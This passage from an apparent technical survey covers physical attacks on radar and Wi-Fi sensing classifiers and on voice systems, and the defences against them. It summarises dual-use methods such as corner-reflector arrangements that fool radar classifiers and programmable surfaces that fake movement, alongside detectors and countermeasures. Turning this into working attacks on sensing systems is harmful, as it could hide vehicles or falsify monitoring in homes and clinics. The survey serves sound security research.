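The attack also depends heavily on the radar's settings, and the attacker must know the radar's position, its resolution and the details of its threshold. Akinwale and colleagues tried 15 combinations of range and speed resolution, and the share of hidden frames exceeded 30% for only four of them. When the detector used the median of the surrounding cells instead of their average, the attack had almost no effect, because a few strong echoes barely change a median.

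The threshold attack and *TileMask* exploit different weaknesses. The threshold attack uses strong neighbouring echoes to fool a detector that compares each cell with its surroundings, but Akinwale and colleagues report that the intrusion remains easy to recognise in the complete grid. *TileMask* alters the pattern a network relies on but leaves enough power for a simple threshold to detect.

Passive metal can also cause a radar to misclassify one activity as another, as in the backdoor by Bi and colleagues described earlier, but that attack requires altered training data.

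### Physically possible changes to radar images

A synthetic-aperture radar travels on an aircraft or satellite and sends pulses from many positions along its path. Software combines the echoes in phase, as if one very long antenna had received them, and produces a detailed image of the ground. People find these images hard to interpret, so neural networks often identify vehicles in them.

Early attacks on networks that classify radar images changed the pixels of the finished image. But as *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) points out, someone on the ground who wants to hide a vehicle can only place objects near it. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) therefore restricted the perturbation to a few artificial scatterers. It used a standard model of radar scattering to calculate how each one would appear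 in the image from physical properties such as its position.

As with spectrograms, a physical attacker can't change the pixels of a radar image independently. A real reflector produces a bright spot whose shape depends on the radar, and moving or resizing the reflector changes many pixels together. An attack that succeeds under this restriction is therefore better evidence of a real vulnerability than one that edits pixels individually.

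The 2022 method doesn't prove that anyone could build the scatterers. It can place them in the vehicle's radar shadow, where no wave arrives and a real object would return no echo. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) calls attacks that neglect the imaging process "pseudo physics". It changes how strongly the surfaces of a three-dimensional vehicle reflect in a simulator, then computes the image from the simulated echoes. This is closer to a covering than to added objects, but a real covering would need materials with the calculated properties.

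In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) modelled ordinary corner reflectors, which consist of three metal plates at right angles. A wave that bounces off all three plates returns towards the radar, so the echo stays strong over about 90 degrees of horizontal viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues searched for one arrangement of reflectors that works on average over many viewing angles, much as audio attackers average over many rooms. Unlike most earlier studies, they did not assume that the attacker knows where the radar will be and can aim the reflectors at it. For four reflectors, the search adjusts only 13 numbers.

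Image formation is linear, so they approximated the altered image as a sum:

image(vehicle + reflectors) ≈ image(vehicle) + image(reflectors)

The experiment adds simulated reflector signals to real radar images of vehicles recorded in the 1990s. With four reflectors, the attack fooled a small convolutional network 69.1% of the time. The attacker knew the network and the radar's technical specifications. The simulation omits that a real reflector can block part of the vehicle and that waves can bounce between the reflector and the vehicle.

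An attacker who doesn't know the network has a harder task. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), perturbations with three scatterers, computed on a surrogate network, fooled three other networks 26% of the time on average. A method for making the perturbations less specific to the surrogate raised the rate to 35%.

According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated any of these attacks by November 2025. Corner reflectors are inexpensive, and the model in *SAIPAS* builds on one whose predictions closely match measurements of real reflectors. The untested step is to place a calculated arrangement of them around a vehicle, fly a radar past it and give the resulting image to a classifier. The success rates are therefore predictions from partly simulated images, whereas *TileMask* was tested on the road.

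### Fixed reflectors and programmable surfaces

Passive reflectors are cheap. The objects in *TileMask* cost about $10 each, the tags in *MetaWave* between a few cents and $30, and the moving reflectors of Akinwale and colleagues less than $100 in total. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of programmable surfaces that fixed surfaces cost less than programmable ones but cannot adapt to the channel in real time. According to *Navigating the Dual-Use Nature and Security Implications of Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025), adding elements to a programmable surface gives it more control but increases the computation, power and hardware it needs.

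| | Fixed reflector or covering | Programmable surface |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | From a few cents to about $100 in these studies | Higher, and rises with the number of elements |
| Viewing angle | Set by its shape: about 1 degree for the flat plate above, about 90 degrees for a corner reflector | Adjustable, but a focused setting suits only a narrow range of directions |
| Moving target | Travels with the target but cannot adapt | Can adapt if it knows where the radar is |
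| False breathing or walking | Only if something moves the reflector | Possible by switching the elements |

A fixed reflector attached to a vehicle moves with it, so the attacker doesn't have to track the vehicle, but the reflector's one shape must work from every direction the attacker expects radar signals to come from. *MetaWave*'s success rates stayed above 90% even when a tag was 12 degrees off its intended orientation. A programmable surface can also serve as a fixed reflector. Kortz and colleagues cloned an object's reflection with a single setting of such a surface.

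A programmable surface must keep changing its settings to follow a moving radar. At 77 GHz, a surface 20 cm wide reflects a beam about 1 degree wide, which is only some 40 cm across at 20 m. The wave's curvature across a surface of width D is also noticeable up to a distance of about 2D²/λ, or roughly 20 m here. As a car approaches from 20 m to 2 m, the surface would therefore have to adjust its focus as the distance changes, as well as its aim if the direction changes.

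## Detecting and resisting manipulated propagation

A defender can make the classifier less sensitive to small changes, look for signs of manipulation in the measurement, or keep the attacker from predicting the channel. Researchers have mostly tested the first two kinds of defence on perturbations that they computed and added to recorded data. A defence that stops such perturbations may do nothing against a reflector that produces a large but natural-looking change.

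### Training the classifier on attacks or noise

Adversarial training shows the network examples of attacks. At each step, a program computes a perturbation δ that misleads the network in its current state, then adjusts the network to reduce

L( f(x), t ) + L( f(x + δ), t )

averaged over the training samples. Randomised smoothing, the method behind the certified defence for modulation classifiers, trains on random noise instead of δ and takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each input.

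*Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues) compares both methods on a network that recognises 276 signs of a sign language. The attacker knows the network and adds a perturbation with 0.05% of the signal's power, or about 2% of its amplitude, directly to the network's input. Random noise of that strength has no effect. The first three rows of the table show how often three attacks succeeded. The one-step attack takes a single step along the gradient of the loss, the iterative attack takes several smaller steps, and DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary between two labels.

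| | No defence | Trained on one-step attacks | Trained on iterative attacks | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 61% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Iterative attack | 86–90% | 15% | 14% | 29% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 75% | 46% | 14% |
| Accuracy without an attack | 98.6% | 93.1% | 86.7% | 98.8% |
| Training time | – | 3.1 hours | 4.2 hours | 9 minutes |

Adversarial training worked best against attacks like those in the training data and left the network vulnerable to DeepFool. Smoothing protected more evenly across attacks and did not reduce accuracy. Strengthening the adversarial training from four steps per training attack to 16 reduced accuracy on ordinary gestures to 16.4%.

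The experiments also included an attacker who doesn't know the network's parameters or its current input. This attacker uses a surrogate trained in a different room to compute one perturbation for all gestures. When the perturbation had 2% of the signal's power, the attack succeeded 89% to 95% of the time without a defence and about 2% of the time with either defence. But even this attacker adds the perturbation to the input file, so the experiment doesn't account for the difficulty of producing it over the air.

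### Why the guarantee does not cover a changed channel

Smoothing can also guarantee that a small perturbation won't change a label. For 70.1% of the test gestures, the system gave the right label and certified that no perturbation with less than 0.005% of the signal's power (0.7% of its amplitude) could change it. To certify one gesture, the network had to label 100,000 noisy copies, which is a lot of computation for a device that must respond immediately.

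Classifying more noisy copies of each input would not extend the guarantee much. Each input contains 18,000 numbers, and the training noise has half the signal's power. If the system adds the same noise in use, the certified radius is only about 2% of the signal's amplitude, even when all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

In Wi-Fi sensing, a changed channel adds ΔH to the measurement, so the guarantee applies if ΔH is small enough. But reflectors easily exceed the limit. If every path became 1% stronger, a change of less than 0.1 dB, the new measurement would lie outside the 0.7% radius, unless the software normalises the signal's strength first. A surface that changes the amplitude by 10% produces a change 14 times the radius. The defender can't choose a much larger radius, because gestures also change the channel, and a network that ignored all changes of that size could not distinguish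 one gesture from another.

The difference between two harmless versions of a sound recording can be larger than the recording itself, as in the delayed-tone example, so a limit on the size of the difference is even less useful for sound.

Yin and colleagues also showed how much an ordinary change of room can affect recognition. An undefended network trained on gestures from a home recognised only 9% of gestures from a laboratory, and one trained on the laboratory gestures recognised 7.8% of those from the home. They tested each defended network only on gestures from the same room as its training data.

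The guarantee can even help an attacker. If a physical deepfake closely matches a genuine recording of another gesture, the system may certify the false label because nearby measurements also receive that label.

### Shuffling the suspicious part of a measurement

Instead of changing the classifier, a defender can try to detect attacked inputs. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, in *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, presented a detector called NoiFi in June 2026. It relies on the fact that a computed perturbation works because its values are in a particular order. The detector works as follows:

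1. A network trained on clean channel measurements reconstructs the input without its noise.
2. The software subtracts the reconstruction from the input, which leaves the noise and any perturbation.
3. It shuffles the values of this remainder at random to make five new versions.
4. The classifier's inner layers turn the original remainder and the shuffled versions into lists of 512 numbers.
5. If the original's list is unusually far from the others, the software reports an attack.

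Shuffling a computed perturbation destroys the pattern that influences the classifier, so the distance is large. The distance stays small for ordinary noise, which is still ordinary noise after shuffling.

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on two collections of Wi-Fi recordings, one of people and one of a robot arm. They set the threshold to flag fewer than 1% of harmless inputs, but even a 1% rate could still produce up to 170 false alarms a day in a sensor that classifies one recording every five seconds. At this threshold, NoiFi detected 84% to 100% of attacks in most tests, but only 45% of one-step attacks on the recordings of people. The check takes about 10 milliseconds per input.

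In the main test, the harmless inputs contained shuffled versions of the attackers' perturbations. This makes the comparison easy, because shuffling such noise again has no important effect. When the harmless inputs contained short bursts of noise instead, NoiFi still ranked an attacked input as more suspicious than a harmless one 97.9% of the time.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the detector and tries to keep the distance small. The more weight this attacker gave to avoiding detection, the less often the attack fooled the classifier, and NoiFi still detected nearly all the successful attacks.

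All of these attacks add computed perturbations to recorded data. A physical deepfake resembles a genuine measurement, so the reconstruction would probably include the false movement and leave little for NoiFi to examine. The method is therefore best suited to detecting attackers who alter pilots, transmit small perturbations or gain access to the data.

### Patterns that natural propagation does not make

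Kortz and colleagues found rectangular steps in RISiren's raw channel. In an empty room, the surface switches the channel between only two states, so the channel jumps at the same moment on every antenna and frequency, and the ratios between the jumps never change. A moving body changes many path lengths, which alters these ratios from moment to moment. Ordinary Wi-Fi receivers may not measure phase reliably, but in an empty room the amplitude also takes only two values, apart from noise.

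A sensor needs frequent packets to distinguish an abrupt change in the channel from smooth movement. At 100 packets a second, a person walking at 1 metre per second can change a path's length by 2 cm between packets, which shifts its phase by 132 degrees at 5.5 GHz and makes the genuine channel seem to jump too. At 1,000 packets a second, the shift is only 13 degrees, but the extra packets take up Wi-Fi airtime.

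With a second receiver, the software could check whether any single position and velocity explains all the measurements. A real walk usually produces different Doppler shifts at two receivers in different places, whereas RISiren's switching produces the same frequencies at both. Several people walking at once would make this check harder.

Laboratory tests by Kortz and colleagues showed that more antennas, wider bands and lower noise also make a physical deepfake harder. Receivers in different parts of the room should be more effective than neighbouring antennas, because their channels are less alike. The defender has to buy additional hardware, though, and the attacker can respond with a larger surface.

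### When the measurement matches a genuine event

No analysis of the measurement can expose a sufficiently good match. Let p be the distribution of measurements that genuine walks produce, including noise, and q the distribution that the attack produces. For any test,

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV(p, q)

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of measurements. If the two distributions are the same, TV is zero, so a test that flags 1% of genuine walks flags at most 1% of false ones. This limit applies to every statistical test and neural network, regardless of its training data.

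The match must hold across the whole measurement. If 2,064 independent readings are each off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the combined error is 4.5 standard deviations. A defender who knew exactly what the genuine channel should be could detect that, but the defender doesn't know how a particular person would have walked, and two genuine walks differ by much more than the noise.

Because genuine events never repeat exactly, a defender could store old measurements and check new ones for near-perfect matches. This would catch an attacker who reuses a recording, but not one who makes a new recording for each attack. To detect the second attacker, the system needs information from outside the measurement, such as a door sensor, a camera or a secret change to the channel by the defender.

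### Encryption, secret pilots and frequency hopping

Encrypting the beamforming feedback (BFI) would prevent an eavesdropper from using it to learn how a surface affects the victim's channel. It would not stop an attacker who already knows this, perhaps from a replica or a mirrored antenna, because the legitimate device would still measure the altered channel and send it in an encrypted report. Encryption would also require changes to devices that follow the current standard, and would disable sensing systems that listen to other devices' feedback.

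Secret pilot symbols protect against a different attacker. *SecCSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence in which an access point sends a random sequence that only it knows, so other devices can neither learn the channel nor forge a useful report. Several cooperating attackers could defeat this defence, and a later version used time-varying keys to change the sequence.

In wireless sensing, pilots known only to the transmitter and the legitimate receiver would make it hard for an attacker to produce a chosen effect by transmitting a signal A. The signal appears in the receiver's channel estimate as GA/X, so the attacker can't choose A to produce a particular result without knowing the pilot X. Secret pilots don't stop an attacker who uses a reflecting surface, because the surface reflects the pilot itself. This adds XΔH to the received signal, and when the receiver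 divides by X, the change to the channel, ΔH, remains in the estimate.

Another consistency check compares the channel in both directions. It can catch a device that sends a false report, but it can detect a surface only if the surface's setting changes between the two measurements, because a fixed setting affects both directions equally.

Frequency hopping should hinder the physical deepfake more than RISiren. If the path via the surface is 3 m longer than the direct path, a 50 MHz hop reverses their relative phase, which ruins an exact match calculated for the old frequency. Paths via different parts of the surface differ much less in length. For a difference of 36 cm, the same hop shifts the phase by only 22 degrees, so most of the reflection stays focused on the receiver and RISiren can still produce its false Doppler lines. Hopping also interrupts ordinary data traffic, and an attacker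 who has learned the channel at every frequency might be able to follow the hops.

A transmitter with several antennas can also vary its beam at random. A surface setting that works for one beam generally fails for another, unless the attacker has matched the channel from every transmitting antenna. The receiver must know the sequence of beams to correct for the changes.

Sometimes the simplest defence is to control the space around the router and the sensor. Programmable surfaces lose much of their effect with distance, so regularly checking this space in a home or clinic would keep attackers from using the best positions. Such checks are less practical in a public building, or where the router stands against an outside wall.

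### A secret change to the channel

A defender with a programmable surface can change the channel secretly and check that the measurement responds correctly. SecCSI does this to detect a device that falsifies its channel report. In the simplest case, each side has one antenna, and an honest device reports

F = D + φS

where D is the direct channel, S is the path through the surface and φ is a phase factor that only the access point knows. The access point uses four settings, φ₁, −φ₁, φ₃ and −φ₃, and checks whether

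(F₁ − F₂) / (2φ₁) = (F₃ − F₄) / (2φ₃)

Both sides should equal S. For example, if D = 1, S = 0.2, and the four factors are 1, −1, i and −i, the honest reports are 1.2, 0.8, 1 + 0.2i and 1 − 0.2i, and both sides equal 0.2. If the device changes its third report to 1.5, the right side becomes 0.1 − 0.25i and the comparison fails.

A device that multiplies all its reports by the same factor passes this comparison, so Liu and colleagues add a second test that examines several antennas or devices together. This test misses the manipulation only if every report in the group contains the same factor, which the access point can prevent by including a report it knows to be genuine.

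They tested the principle in an echo-free chamber, using a rotating steel plate instead of a programmable surface, and simulated the false reports by multiplying the measured channels by random factors. With one antenna on each side, a constant factor cancels out of the second test's formula, so it is unclear why the paper reports a definite alarm in that case.

In simulations with perfect channel estimates, honest devices caused no false alarms. With poor estimates and four antennas on each side, no alarm threshold could both detect more than 95% of false reports and keep false alarms below 25%, because the first required a threshold of at most 1.3 and the second required one above 1.4.

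SecCSI offers little protection against the physical deepfake. If the attacker's surface doesn't change during the four measurements, its reflection becomes part of D and all the honest reports are consistent. If it does change, the comparison may fail, but a walking person can also make it fail. In four rounds of 10 milliseconds each, a person walking at 1 metre per second can change a path's length by 8 cm, about one and a half wavelengths at 5.5 GHz. The method is better suited to a communication link in a still room than to a sensor that detects movement.

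A closed computer case is a more favourable environment for detection. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used two antennas inside a desktop computer to detect the insertion of a needle 0.3 mm thick. The system compares the current radio channel with a reference recorded in a trusted environment. An attacker who has copied the computer might know the reference and transmit a signal to hide the needle's effect. To counter this, the system includes a 64-element reconfigurable surface, uses a separate reference for each surface setting, and keeps the current setting secret.

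According to Shaygan Tabar and colleagues, this makes signal manipulation harder. The surface also changes how sensitive the system is to a needle at a given position. With 7 GHz of bandwidth and a fixed surface setting, the system detected the needle at all 250 positions, but with 20 MHz it missed the needle at 77.2% of them, even at a favourable frequency. Other surface settings improved or worsened this result, so the defender has to search for good ones. The researchers set the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in their measurements, but a computer in daily use may vary more.

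The same approach is harder to use in a room. People, doors and furniture keep changing the channel, so the defender has no lasting reference.

### What happens when both sides have a surface

In *The Battle of Metasurfaces*, Staat and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender identical surfaces with 256 elements. The channel becomes

H = H_other + H_A + H_B + H_AB

where H_A and H_B are the paths through each surface and H_AB contains the paths that reflect from both. H_other contains all remaining paths.

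In the basic experiment, one surface tries to strengthen the signal between two antennas while the other tries to weaken it. Theory slightly favours the weakening side. Suppose each surface can contribute a share r of the original amplitude, the weakening surface has no phase error, and the strengthening surface is off by an angle φ. Without H_AB, the resulting power relative to the original is

1 − 2r(1 − r)(1 − cos φ)

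For r = 0.5 and φ = 30°, this is 0.93, a loss of only 0.3 dB. The argument relies on the assumption that the weakening surface aligns its phases more accurately, which Staat and colleagues consider likely because cancellation depends on accurate alignment.

In practice, other factors had larger effects:

- **Timing.** When each surface found its setting while the other stayed fixed, the final signal was 2 dB below its original level. When both searched at once, it ended 2.5 dB above, because each search mistook the other surface's changes for its own.
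- **Speed.** In another simultaneous test, the weakening side prevailed when both searched at the same speed. The strengthening side prevailed once it was faster.
- **Search method.** Changing one element at a time worked against an inactive opponent but failed against one that changed many elements together.
- **Size and position.** The surface with more active elements usually prevailed. A strengthening surface prevailed within 0.5 m of its antenna but not farther away, while the opposing surface stayed 0.3 m from the other antenna.
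- **Orientation.** A weakening surface prevailed when it was turned by up to 30 degrees, but lost influence at larger angles.

When the surfaces faced each other, the paths in H_AB usually helped the weakening side further. The two simultaneous experiments had opposite results at equal speed, so neither side has a general advantage. Both sides had accurate measurements of the contested channel, which a real attacker or defender may lack.

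One defence tested against RISiren's false movement is a second surface near the victim's receiver, with a fixed setting chosen to minimise the fluctuations. The attacker's reflection also reaches this surface, which sends the receiver a second copy of each change. If that copy has the opposite phase, the changes cancel even though the defender's setting stays fixed. The fixed reflection can also shift the phase of the static channel so that the attacker's switching has less effect on the received amplitude.

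The false walking and standing-up patterns largely disappeared from the spectrograms, which is good evidence that the defence can remove the false signal. However, the researchers did not report how well a classifier then recognised real movement, and a setting that reduces fluctuations might also weaken the signal of a genuine fall. The defender must first notice the attack, for example from its abrupt steps, and should search for the setting while nobody is moving.

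An eavesdropper can use the same method against a resident's protective surface. Doing so raised detection of movement from 45% to 86% despite IRShield. The eavesdropper chose the attacking surface's setting while IRShield ran a different random sequence from the one in the final test, so the attack doesn't require knowing IRShield's sequence in advance. The paper doesn't specify which orientation of the protective surface the two percentages apply to.

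IRShield was harder to defeat than Protego because it uses more settings. Protego's four settings produce four channels, so an eavesdropper needs to cancel three differences to make them equal. IRShield keeps choosing new random settings, so an eavesdropper using one fixed setting would have to cancel the separate effects of up to 256 elements. For the same reason, a defender's fixed surface would probably be less effective against a physical deepfake than against RISiren, which uses only two settings.

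In every case study, one side eventually kept a fixed setting, so the experiments don't show what would happen if both sides continued to adapt. Staat and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Echo removal, microphone arrays and live voices

There is less evidence on defences against manipulated sound propagation. Software that removes reverberation could counter computed echoes and room-triggered backdoors, but in the TrojanRoom experiments, cancelling the echo also made the system worse at understanding legitimate users who spoke from a distance. Echo removal is also unlikely to correct a voice altered by a tube, because the tube's resonances are already in the sound that enters the room.

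A microphone array can favour sound from one direction. When software aligns the signals of four microphones on a talker, the talker's amplitude grows fourfold and unrelated noise only twofold, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB. This helps against an interfering loudspeaker elsewhere in the room, but not when one loudspeaker plays both the speech and the perturbation.

An array also strengthens the direct sound relative to the echoes. If the echoes at the four microphones were unrelated, the 6 dB gain would equal the effect of halving the distance to the talker, for example from 1.5 m to 75 cm. TrojanRoom's backdoor became clearly less reliable only when the talker was right next to the microphone, so four microphones would probably not stop it. Small arrays also separate directions poorly at low frequencies, where the wavelength is much larger than the array.

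Liveness checks help against attacks that need a loudspeaker, such as a recording with computed reverberation. They do not stop a person who speaks through a tube or activates a backdoor with their own voice. Detectors that examine the input itself don't depend on the attacker using a loudspeaker. Shahriar and colleagues also tried NoiFi on spectrograms of 35 spoken commands, and it ranked attacked inputs as more suspicious than harmless ones at least 89.8% of the time. They computed the perturbations digitally and did not test altered echoes or sounds recorded in a room.
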